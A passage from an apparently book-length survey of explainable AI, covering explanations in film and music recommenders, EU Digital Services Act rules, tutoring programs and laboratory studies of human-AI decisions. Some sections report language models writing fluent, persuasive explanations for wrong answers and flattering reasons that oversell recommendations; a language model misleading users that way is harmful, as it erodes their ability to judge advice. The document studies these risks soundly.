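| Scrutability | She can tell the system that it is wrong about her |
| Trust | She has more confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | She chooses films she turns out to like |
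| Persuasiveness | She watches what the system recommends |
| Efficiency | She decides faster |
| Satisfaction | She finds the service easier or more pleasant to use |

Bilgic and Mooney's chart shows persuasiveness conflicting with effectiveness. Tintarev and Masthoff expected explanations to work better when tailored to the reader. When they tested this, they found a less obvious conflict, between effectiveness and satisfaction.

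In their camera experiment, 47 people each rated four cameras on a seven-point scale after reading a short explanation, then again after reading Amazon reviews. One group's explanations always gave the type, brand and price, while the other's covered the three features each person had called most important. After the reviews, ratings changed by an average of 1.14 points with the standard features and 1.88 with the tailored ones. Yet people rated the tailored explanations themselves higher, at 3.27 out of 7 compared with 2.38. They also declined to give an initial rating only 1.6% of the time with tailored explanations, compared with 16.7% with standard ones. Two experiments with films had similar results, although the differences in how much ratings changed were small enough to be due to chance.

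In a fourth experiment, 48 people watched the films, which were shorts of 3 to 30 minutes. The plainest explanation, whether a film was in the top 50 shorts on the Internet Movie Database, led to the smallest change of opinion, at 1.09 points compared with 1.78 for standard features and 1.69 for tailored ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers of the plain explanation declined to give a first rating 29% of the time, and the ratings they did give were often near the middle of the scale, where a rating can change by only about three points. Tailoring also lost its appeal in this experiment, probably because it often meant naming actors the participants had never heard of.

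The same experiment produced the best evidence that explanations help at all. People declined to rate a film 36% of the time when they saw only its title, but only 16% of the time when any of the three explanations appeared beside it. The researchers chose the items at random in all four experiments, so the results reflect the effect of the explanations, not the quality of a recommender's picks.

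### Whether a film recommender needs to explain itself

On Rosenfeld and Richardson's scale of need, a film recommender may belong at the lowest level, where explanations are not helpful. A bad recommendation wastes an evening at most, and the viewer can switch the film off after ten minutes. She can learn more about it from a trailer than from a chart of strangers' ratings. Reading a reason for each of 20 titles takes time, and the MovieLens field study did not show that explanations helped users choose better.

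In this case, the recommender is assumed to be designed to find films she will like. Suppose instead that the service earns more when she watches its own productions, so it adds 0.4 to their predicted ratings before it sorts the list. The film with a prediction of 4.2 now counts as 4.6 and moves ahead of another company's film at 4.5. The chart of her neighbours' ratings is still accurate, and "because you watched *Alien*" may still be true. But the film is at the top because of the bonus, and none of the usual explanations would reveal that, since they explain the predicted rating rather than the order of the list, which is what she needs explained.

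Rosenfeld and Richardson expect that explanations in recommenders will probably have to persuade people to choose a particular action. That is harmless if the action suits the user, but a company's income can depend on things other than what suits the user. EDRi argues in *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* that Meta has an interest in steering people towards feeds where it can show as many targeted advertisements as possible. Netflix also sells advertising, and Lazzaro (2026) reports in *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming* that the company uses AI to personalise both its recommendations and its advertisements.

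Viewers also cannot rely entirely on judging a film for themselves. In an experiment summarised in a University of Michigan lecture, Cosley and colleagues randomly raised or lowered the predicted ratings shown beside films, and the ratings people then gave moved in the same direction. Recommenders learn from those ratings, so an inflated prediction can lead to ratings that partly confirm it.

The stakes also rise when a recommender makes thousands of small choices for the same person. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission objected, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that the more users interact with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case falls under the parts of the Digital Services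 Act, the EU's law on online platforms, that deal with assessing and reducing risks. The explanation "Because you watched similar videos" would be faithful, but it would do little for someone caught in such a feed, who would still need a way to stop it.

### What users can change, and Article 27

Large services offer some control of this kind. In 2022, TikTok added a panel that lists general reasons for showing a video, such as the user's past likes or the video's popularity in their country. YouTube lets people mark a video "not interested", block a channel or delete entries from their viewing history. Netflix is testing a feature called AI Discover with a limited group of American subscribers. Moss (2026) reports in *Netflix launches new AI discover option to find what to watch* that these subscribers choose a theme such as "Scare Me" or "Family Movie Night", narrow it down, and can ask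 for "Something Different" if they don't like the suggestions. The theme is both a request and a reason, because a viewer who chose "Scare Me" knows why she is being offered horror films.

A feedback button is useful only if the recommender responds to it. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers. Blocking a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while clicking "not interested" prevented only 11%.

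Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Platforms must explain why the system suggests certain information, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the platform where the content is ordered.

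The duty to explain requires only a general account of the system, in a document few people read, and not the reason for a particular recommendation. The law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded* that platforms need not disclose every parameter. The Act exempts most small companies. It also defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes material at its users' request, so it covers YouTube and TikTok but generally not a subscription service streaming films it has licensed or made. The hidden bonus for a service's own productions could well count as a main parameter, but the Act would not oblige such a subscription service to reveal it.

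The duty to offer control has had more effect. A separate provision, Article 38, requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a court case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta over how it offered this feed. Facebook and Instagram users could choose an unprofiled feed, but the apps went back to the profiled one whenever users reopened them or moved to another section. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this breached Articles 27 and 38. It ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice until the user changed it, and to make the option easy to find.

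Meta made the changes in January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then, Meta had dropped from that appeal its objections to the finding of a breach. It still disputes the finding and plans to contest it in separate proceedings, and it has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri points out that the European Commission has issued no guidance on how such controls should look, and that nobody yet knows how many people will use them.

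### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a fluent, personal reason for any film, so explanations are no longer limited in practice to a few stock phrases, as Tintarev and Masthoff's were. However, the reason may not reflect how the film was chosen. If the model receives only the film's description and the viewer's history, it has no access to the calculation that ranked the film and can only write a justification.

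Research on how well such reasons work has lagged behind the technology. In *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models*, Said (2025) searched two years of computing literature up to November 2024 and found 232 articles, only six of which directly addressed the subject. One of the largest reported effects comes from Spotify, which in December 2024 described tests of short explanations written by a language model for its music recommendations. Spotify reported that in some cases listeners were up to four times as likely to click on a recommendation that had an explanation, especially for less familiar music.

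Clicks measure persuasion, as the MovieLens scores did. Listeners would click more after reading something true and useful about an obscure musician, but also after reading a sentence that flatters their taste and oversells the record. Overselling is a real possibility, because laboratory experiments have found that language models can write persuasive explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. Bilgic and Mooney's method could distinguish these two kinds of explanation. It would be quicker for music than for books or films, because a listener can rate a song from its explanation, play it, and rate it again within a few minutes.

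## Tutoring programs that explain their hints

A tutoring program succeeds only if the student can later do the work without it. A student who gets every exercise right with the program's help may have learned nothing, so counting the right answers they produce together can be misleading, even though that count matters when an agent supports a decision.

A tutoring program can explain the subject matter or its own logic. Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 25. The program might explain that she should subtract 5 from both sides to keep them equal. Or it might explain why it stepped in at this line and chose this hint, and give its estimate of how likely she is to have the skill. Rosenfeld and Richardson, who consider explanation critical in tutoring, conflate the two. They treat hints as the tutor's explanations, but they use "explainability" to mean explaining the agent's logic,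 which a hint about subtracting 5 doesn't do.

### How a tutor estimates what a student knows

A step-based tutor checks each line of a student's work as well as the final answer. The best-known family, the Cognitive Tutors, grew out of research in the 1980s that tested John Anderson's theory of human thinking. Such a program holds rules for solving the problem, much as MYCIN held rules for diagnosis, and often rules for common mistakes too. If a student rewrites 3x + 5 = 20 as 3x = 25, the program searches for a rule that produces that step. It finds no correct rule, but the faulty rule "move the number across without changing its sign" matches, so the program can offer a hint written for that mistake.

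The program also keeps a running estimate of each skill, which researchers call knowledge tracing. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it stores the probability that she does. It needs four numbers. Suppose the probability that she knows the skill before she answers is 0.4, and the chance of a slip, a wrong answer despite knowing the skill, is 0.1. The chance of guessing right without knowing it is 0.2, and the chance of learning it from one attempt is 0.1.

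A wrong answer can come about in two ways. Either she knows the skill and slipped, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or she doesn't know it and failed to guess, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The probability that she knew the skill, given her wrong answer, is therefore

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) ≈ 0.08.

The program then allows for what she may have learned from the attempt:

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17.

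A right answer would have raised the estimate to about 0.78 instead.

Suppose the designers set the program to offer a hint whenever the estimate is below 30%. A faithful explanation of the hint would read: "You got this step wrong. The estimated chance that you have this skill has fallen from 40% to 17%, and this program offers a hint below 30%." This also shows the student how little evidence the estimate rests on. If she had misread 20 as 30, she would have written 3x = 25 using correct algebra. The calculation used only the fact that her answer was wrong, so it could not distinguish a misreading from a missing skill. If she knows why the hint appeared and realizes she only misread the number, she can safely ignore it.

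Bayesian knowledge tracing doesn't work where first attempts nearly always fail. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that beginners in programming rarely get a solution right the first time, often because of a misplaced symbol, so the method would estimate that they never learn. Their Python tutor estimates a student's starting level, how fast she learns and how far she could get. It bases these estimates on a language model's count of her serious attempts and its rating of her conversations with the program's chatbot. The tutor then simulates many possible sequences of exercises and gives her an exercise at the difficulty with which the best sequence begins.

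In an experiment during a five-month course at ten high schools in Taipei, all students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half received exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard, while for the other half a program adapted the exercises to its estimate of what each student knew. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adaptive exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The groups differed only in how their exercises were chosen, so a better estimate of what students know can help them even if nobody explains it. This estimate is also harder to explain than the 17% above, because it combines many signals and no student could redo the calculation.

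### A tutor that explained its hints

In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati, Barral and colleagues tested explanations of a tutoring program's own logic. The program teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, which require giving each variable a value without breaking any rule, as in a timetable with no clashes. Students explore the algorithm by clicking through worked puzzles, and the program gives hints about how they use its tools.

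The researchers had recorded 110 earlier students and grouped them by behaviour and by how much they learned. Those who learned less, for instance, typically reset the puzzle often. After every click, the tutor compares the current student's behaviour with these patterns and gives her a score for each group. In the researchers' example, a student matches none of the patterns for higher learners, so her score for that group is 0. She matches patterns worth 432 of the 1,383 points for lower learners, so her score for that group is 0.31. The tutor classes her as a lower learner, ranks the hints that address her behaviour, and shows her the top one, a message that she has used the Reset button excessively.

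A button beside the hint opens up to six pages of explanation. Three pages explain why the student received the hint and why the tutor classed her as a lower learner, and the other three explain how it calculated the scores and ranks. The tutor fills in these pages from its current calculation, so they are faithful, although the researchers left out some details of how it works to avoid overwhelming students. Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the pages don't explain the underlying cause. They can show that people who frequently reset learned less, but not why resetting would hurt a student's learning, or whether those people reset because they were already lost.

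The researchers recruited 72 university students. The tutor classified 25 of them as not needing hints, which left 30 who could open explanations and 17 who could not. The researchers excluded six of the 30 from the comparison because they never opened an explanation. The remaining 24 took a test before and after the session and gained 49% of the points they could have gained, compared with 45% for the group without explanations, a difference well within chance. But the 24 rated the hints as more helpful, trusted the tutor more to give appropriate ones, and were keener to have hints again.

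Students' ratings of how well they understood why they had received the hints did not rise significantly. The explanations raised trust without clearly improving the understanding that was supposed to justify it. Dropping the six students who never opened an explanation also favours the explanations, because everyone left in that group had been interested enough to open one, while the comparison group included students who might not have.

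Explanations may have helped some students more than others. Students who scored low on conscientiousness, a personality trait that covers self-control and planning, tended to learn more with explanations, while those who scored high tended to learn less. Conati and colleagues suggest that diligent students follow a hint anyway, while others need a reason. The finding is tentative because the researchers checked eleven traits and abilities for an effect on learning. Even if none had any effect, eleven independent checks would have about a 32% chance of producing at least one result this strong. Explanations also made the hints less confusing for good readers and more confusing for weaker readers, which makes sense given how much text the pages contain.

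Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, followed this up with students who scored low on both conscientiousness and need for cognition, the inclination to enjoy effortful thinking. In the earlier study, people low in need for cognition had paid less attention to the explanations. The new version opened the first page automatically with each hint and asked students to reconsider if they closed the explanations within 27 seconds. The 20 students who used this version looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the 16 who had to click a button. They also gained 70% of the available points, while the other group gained 20%.

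That is a difference of almost three standard deviations, roughly twenty times the effect of five months of adaptive exercises in Taipei. The study needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because the effect is so large for a few pages of text and the groups were so small. The evidence is also mixed, since two students in the comparison group studied the later pages for longer than anyone else and both learned very little. Still, the result suggests that researchers can miss the value of an explanation because the students who need it don't click on it.

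Short reasons may be enough to help students learn. Bahel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hostetter and colleagues with a probability tutor that suggested whether a student should solve a problem alone, work on it with the tutor, or watch the tutor solve it. The tutor gave a one-sentence reason to follow each suggestion, worded differently for students who wanted to learn and those who wanted to finish quickly. These sentences improved learning, even though they justified the suggestion without explaining how the tutor had arrived at it.

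### When students can ask for the whole solution

Chat assistants can explain subject matter far more fluently than older tutoring programs, and they usually explain all of it unless a developer restricts them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) call current AI systems short-sighted collaborators for this reason. A human mentor puts the other person's growth ahead of immediate results, while these systems give instant, complete responses and refuse only on safety grounds.

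Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such help on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Their study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. In autumn 2023, about 50 mathematics classes each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised.

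The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period only. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4, which was instructed to tutor the student and follow her requests carefully. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions to ask for the student's own work first, reveal as little as possible, and never give the full solution. These instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common student mistakes from the teachers.

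| Condition during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The chatbot GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. A second chatbot, GPT Tutor, more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did about as well on the exam as those who had used only books. The scores for both chatbots are adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

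Bastani and colleagues concluded that most students using GPT Base were copying its answers. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" GPT Base's arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, even though students who were reading the solutions would have caught the slips more easily. The researchers found little sign that GPT Base harmed learning by teaching wrong methods, although it gave the correct answer only about half the time. Students scored worse on practice problems where its reasoning was often faulty, but there was no evidence that they also did worse on the matching exam problems, as they should have if they had learned the faulty methods.

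A full solution contains both the explanation and the answer, and a student who wants marks needs only the answer. Practice scores counted towards final grades in this experiment, so students could raise their grades by copying. GPT Tutor made copying difficult, but it also had the correct solutions, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of giving accurate help. GPT Base's faulty reasoning did no damage, which suggests that withholding answers mattered more. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports a similar gap between assisted and unassisted work in a later experiment on mathematical proof. Students with a language-model tutor averaged 99.6% on homework, compared with 96.6% for those still waiting for access, but scored no better on the midterm exam.

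Complete explanations do not always harm learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave people worked solutions to mathematics problems and measured a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who could use AI while learning an unfamiliar topic scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on later tests, and the gain was still there after a week. These students were writing an analytical essay, which has no single answer to copy, and part of the benefit came from spending less time writing and more time finding information.

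### Tutors that hold back

Recent trials have tested language models that guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When students got the first question of a mathematics unit wrong, they received either a hint that experts had written in advance for that mistake or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

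On a second try at the same question, 65% of students succeeded after a written hint, 91% after a chat with a human tutor and 93% after a chat with LearnLM. The first question of the next unit was harder because it covered a new topic, and the success rates were 56.2%, 60.7% and 66.2%, in the same order. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on that question is uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from a 1.4-point disadvantage to a 12.4-point advantage, but both kinds of chat did better than the written hint. The hint addressed the student's specific mistake, but explaining the error accurately was less useful than discussing it with the student.

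The supervising tutors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change. They most often intervened because LearnLM moved too slowly. It kept prompting students to explain why an answer was right after they had found it and wanted to move on, and some became frustrated and lost interest. The trial therefore measured LearnLM with human tutors correcting this problem.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance directly with full solutions, without the human supervisor. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used the same practice program in March 2026. After a wrong answer, half saw the worked solution. The other half had an AI tutor that led them through the problem step by step. When these students asked for help getting started, the tutor offered two possible first steps,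 one reflecting a common misconception, and they had to choose between them.

Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. The researchers also required a random half of all the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Within that half, students with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on a question like the ones they had practised first. They scored no higher on the equivalent question from a topic they had not practised. The gain was borderline statistically significant, although it was about as large as the benefit of the practice itself.

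These effects are much smaller than the averages from meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) reports gains in knowledge and skills of 0.90 standard deviations when a language model acts as a tutor and 0.44 when it is a passive tool. The larger gain from tutoring agrees with the Turkish experiment, but the sizes of both gains are doubtful. In another collection of 51 studies, Chung and colleagues found that most of those measuring learning lasted eight weeks or less, typically with about 36 students in each group. The large trials also used a harder comparison, since the students in Tennessee without AI still had videos, feedback and worked solutions.

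### Whether a tutor has to explain itself

Rosenfeld and Richardson claim that explanation is critical in tutoring. This is hard to dispute if hints count as explanations, because a tutor that never commented on the work would be little more than a list of exercises. But a good hint is deliberately incomplete, because the student learns by supplying the missing part. A doctor deciding whether to follow a program's advice, by contrast, has no reason to want part of the argument withheld.

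Calling explanations of the tutor's own logic "critical" is too strong. In Conati and colleagues' study, students who could not see why the tutor had chosen a hint learned about as much as those who could, but with groups of 24 and 17 students, the study could have detected only a large difference. The follow-up suggests that such explanations help some students, particularly those who would otherwise pay them little attention.

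Explaining a tutor's logic can also help students exploit it. A student who learns that two wrong answers in a row bring a fuller hint can enter two wrong answers on purpose. If she learns that the tutor classes students who reset often as lower learners, she can improve its assessment of her by no longer resetting, without understanding the algorithm any better. Explaining a refusal carries less risk. GPT Tutor could truthfully have told students that its instructions forbade full solutions because copying them might leave students worse prepared for the exam. That would have given a frustrated student a reason to keep working without revealing the answer.

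Many tutors built on language models have no explicit estimate of what the student knows that they could explain. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined 88 studies in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that only 20 of the systems explicitly modelled what the learner knew, and only 14 used that model to choose what to do next. A tutor without such a model could still produce a fluent explanation of why a student needed a particular hint, but users would have no recorded estimate to check it against.

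Students judge their own learning badly, so when a tutor keeps an estimate of it, they have good reason to want to see that estimate. In the Turkish experiment, students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Researchers call a display of the tutor's estimates an open learner model. Conati and colleagues cite work by Long and Aleven in which such a display had a positive effect in an algebra tutor designed to help students assess themselves.

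The estimate can also be wrong. In the equation example, three right answers in a row would raise it from 0.17 to 0.97. The rule in Tennessee required the same streak. Among students without the AI tutor, the rule increased the share who achieved the streak by 28.7 percentage points but did not raise their scores a week later. A tutor that shows a student a 97% chance that she knows a skill may be reporting its calculation accurately and still be wrong about what she will remember next week.

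## Laboratory tests of advice with and without explanations

Researchers can use laboratory experiments to test Rosenfeld and Richardson's claim that explanations are critical for decision support. They show one group an agent's answers, show another group both the answers and the agent's reasons, and count how many questions each group gets right.

When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, explanations that merely persuade them to accept its advice will also raise their scores, so counting correct answers can mislead. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that this could account for nearly all the earlier successes they reviewed. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained itself. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so they would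 have scored higher by accepting its every answer without reading the explanations.

### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group.

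For each task, one group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, a program called LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. LIME approximates an AI's behaviour on one example with a simpler model. No program at the time could write usable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers shortened the explanations in a preparation book. Because the book explained only the correct options, the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same style.

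On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. On all three tasks, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations never improved accuracy significantly.

Explaining the AI's chosen answer had two opposite effects that were not visible in the overall scores. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, it made people more accurate when the AI was right (a rose in the accuracy formula) and less accurate when the AI was wrong (r fell). The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

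Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve, possibly because they still had to work out the right answer themselves. They still liked these explanations. On the LSAT questions, 63% of those who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

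### What hundreds of experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Where people were better, the pair beat them by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments used the same interface for each task and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People working alone were right about only 55% of hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro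 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

Explanations made no significant difference. Pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.25 in experiments with explanations and 0.21 in those without, and the authors suggested that researchers give the subject less attention. That conclusion is too broad, because the average combines highlighted words, charts and written arguments across many tasks, and helpful explanations could be cancelling out harmful ones. The comparison is also between different experiments, which varied in much more than whether they included an explanation.

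An update in October 2026 covers generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched the literature for *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 higher than people alone. Only 171 of the results also measured the AI alone, and in these the pair scored 0.35 lower than the better partner alone.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The paper presents the finding as exploratory, partly because the analysis tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Explanations could also produce such a gain just by making people accept more of a good AI's answers, a weakness that Bansal and colleagues identified in comparisons with people working alone.

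### Visual puzzles and a rise in confidence

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Their 27 participants, all master's students, solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and students chose the missing panel from eight options. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. At each stage, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

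In one half of the session, the explanations were short texts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model. In the other half, they were heatmaps from a neural network trained on such puzzles. To make a heatmap, the researchers covered small squares of the image one at a time and measured how much the network's score for its chosen answer changed.

| What the student had seen | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
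|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| The puzzle and the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| The puzzle, the answer and its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations also did not help students catch the AI's mistakes. In the trials the researchers analysed to check this, students were right 33.7% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw the explanation.

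The staged design may understate the effect of explanations, because students had already settled on an answer twice before they saw an explanation. No group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence could also have come from the third look itself.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, so people's confidence is a poor measure of how much an explanation has helped them. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

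### Two tasks with opposite results

Cohen and colleagues then compared several forms of support, each with a separate group of 20 students. In one experiment, 100 students worked on ten hard visual puzzles, and in another, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. For the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and all the explanations except the expert ones, which came from Bansal and colleagues.

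| Task and support | Right answers adopted (a) | Error recovery rate (r) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
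| LSAT: answer and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. Every form of support, including the AI's answer alone, at least doubled this rate, but none did significantly better than the others. Students who read the language model's explanations corrected few of its errors, which suggests that the text made wrong answers convincing. But the differences between forms of support in how often students corrected the AI's errors narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

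The low figure of 16.2% also rests on little data. Twenty students each received four wrong answers, and they recovered in 13 of those 80 cases, compared with 30 in the group that saw probabilities. The two groups' advice came from different AI systems, and the researchers selected the puzzles separately for each group, so one group's wrong answers may have been easier to catch.

On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations clearly helped. The figures agree with the accuracy formula:

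0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.535 + 0.190 = 0.725.

This was the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. It was 24 percentage points more accurate than the students who saw only the answer. About 16 of those points came from adopting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The explanations therefore raised both a and r, whereas those in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had raised one but lowered the other. Even so, the students corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

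The evidence for better accuracy is stronger than the evidence for better recovery. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for both, which is very unlikely for two different measures, so one is probably a copying error. All the recovery rates also depend on the same four wrong answers, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to catch.

The LSAT experiment also had no group working without AI. The students who saw only the AI's answer scored below the AI, and they might have scored higher with no advice. Bansal and colleagues' participants had averaged 67% alone on LSAT questions, but they were different people answering a different selection of questions. The 72.5% is therefore higher than the AI's score, but it is unclear whether it is also higher than what the students would have scored alone.

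Fixing the AI's accuracy at 60% made its errors common enough to study, but it also made the AI easier to beat. Suppose students kept adopting 89.2% of right answers and recovering from 47.5% of wrong ones as the AI improved. The pair would match the AI when

p = r / (r + 1 − a) = 0.475 / 0.583 ≈ 0.81.

With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the pair would be right only 87% of the time. Real users would probably accept more answers from a better AI, but they might also stop looking for its rarer mistakes. An experiment that tests only one level of AI accuracy cannot show which change would matter more.

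### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

In the leading account of these mixed results, *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. If checking takes as much work as solving the problem, the person may as well solve it without help or accept the answer on trust.

In their main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a large maze. Someone who sees only the answer "yes" has to search the maze to check it, but if the AI draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a film review don't help in this way. They may show that the AI noticed praise for the special effects, but she still has to read the whole review to know whether it is positive.

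A line that reaches a maze's exit without crossing a wall proves the AI's answer, even if the AI drew the line after reaching that answer. A justification can therefore be more useful than a faithful explanation of how the AI found the route. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help a user understand an AI over time, but they think checking the answer matters more for a single decision.

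Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let the user check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the human-AI pair outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it had also done so without explanations. However, the results were already known when Fok and Weld sorted them, and "easy to check" is loose enough that hindsight could have influenced how they classified the studies.

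Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea by varying how hard it was to check the AI's answers. Across five studies, 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was wrong one time in five. The easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. In some groups, the AI also highlighted its proposed route, which passed through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

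Highlighting reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but made no measurable difference in the easy or medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too. Written directions for the same route, such as "left, left, up", took more work to follow, and people accepted more wrong answers with them than with the highlighted route. In another study, overreliance fell when the researchers paid more for accuracy, so people seem to check more when they benefit more from doing so.

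False explanations were unusually easy to spot in the mazes because every one contained a visible error. A language model can give a false reason without one, but other cues can still make its answers easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the model also provided sources, and that they took inconsistencies in an explanation as a sign that it might be unreliable.

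Cohen and colleagues' experiments with visual puzzles fit the account well, since neither texts nor heatmaps helped students much. To check a text about how the shapes change, a student has to find each shape in the grid, test the rule and make sure that no other option fits better, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. A heatmap shows where the network was sensitive to changes, but a student can't tell from that whether the network's answer is right.

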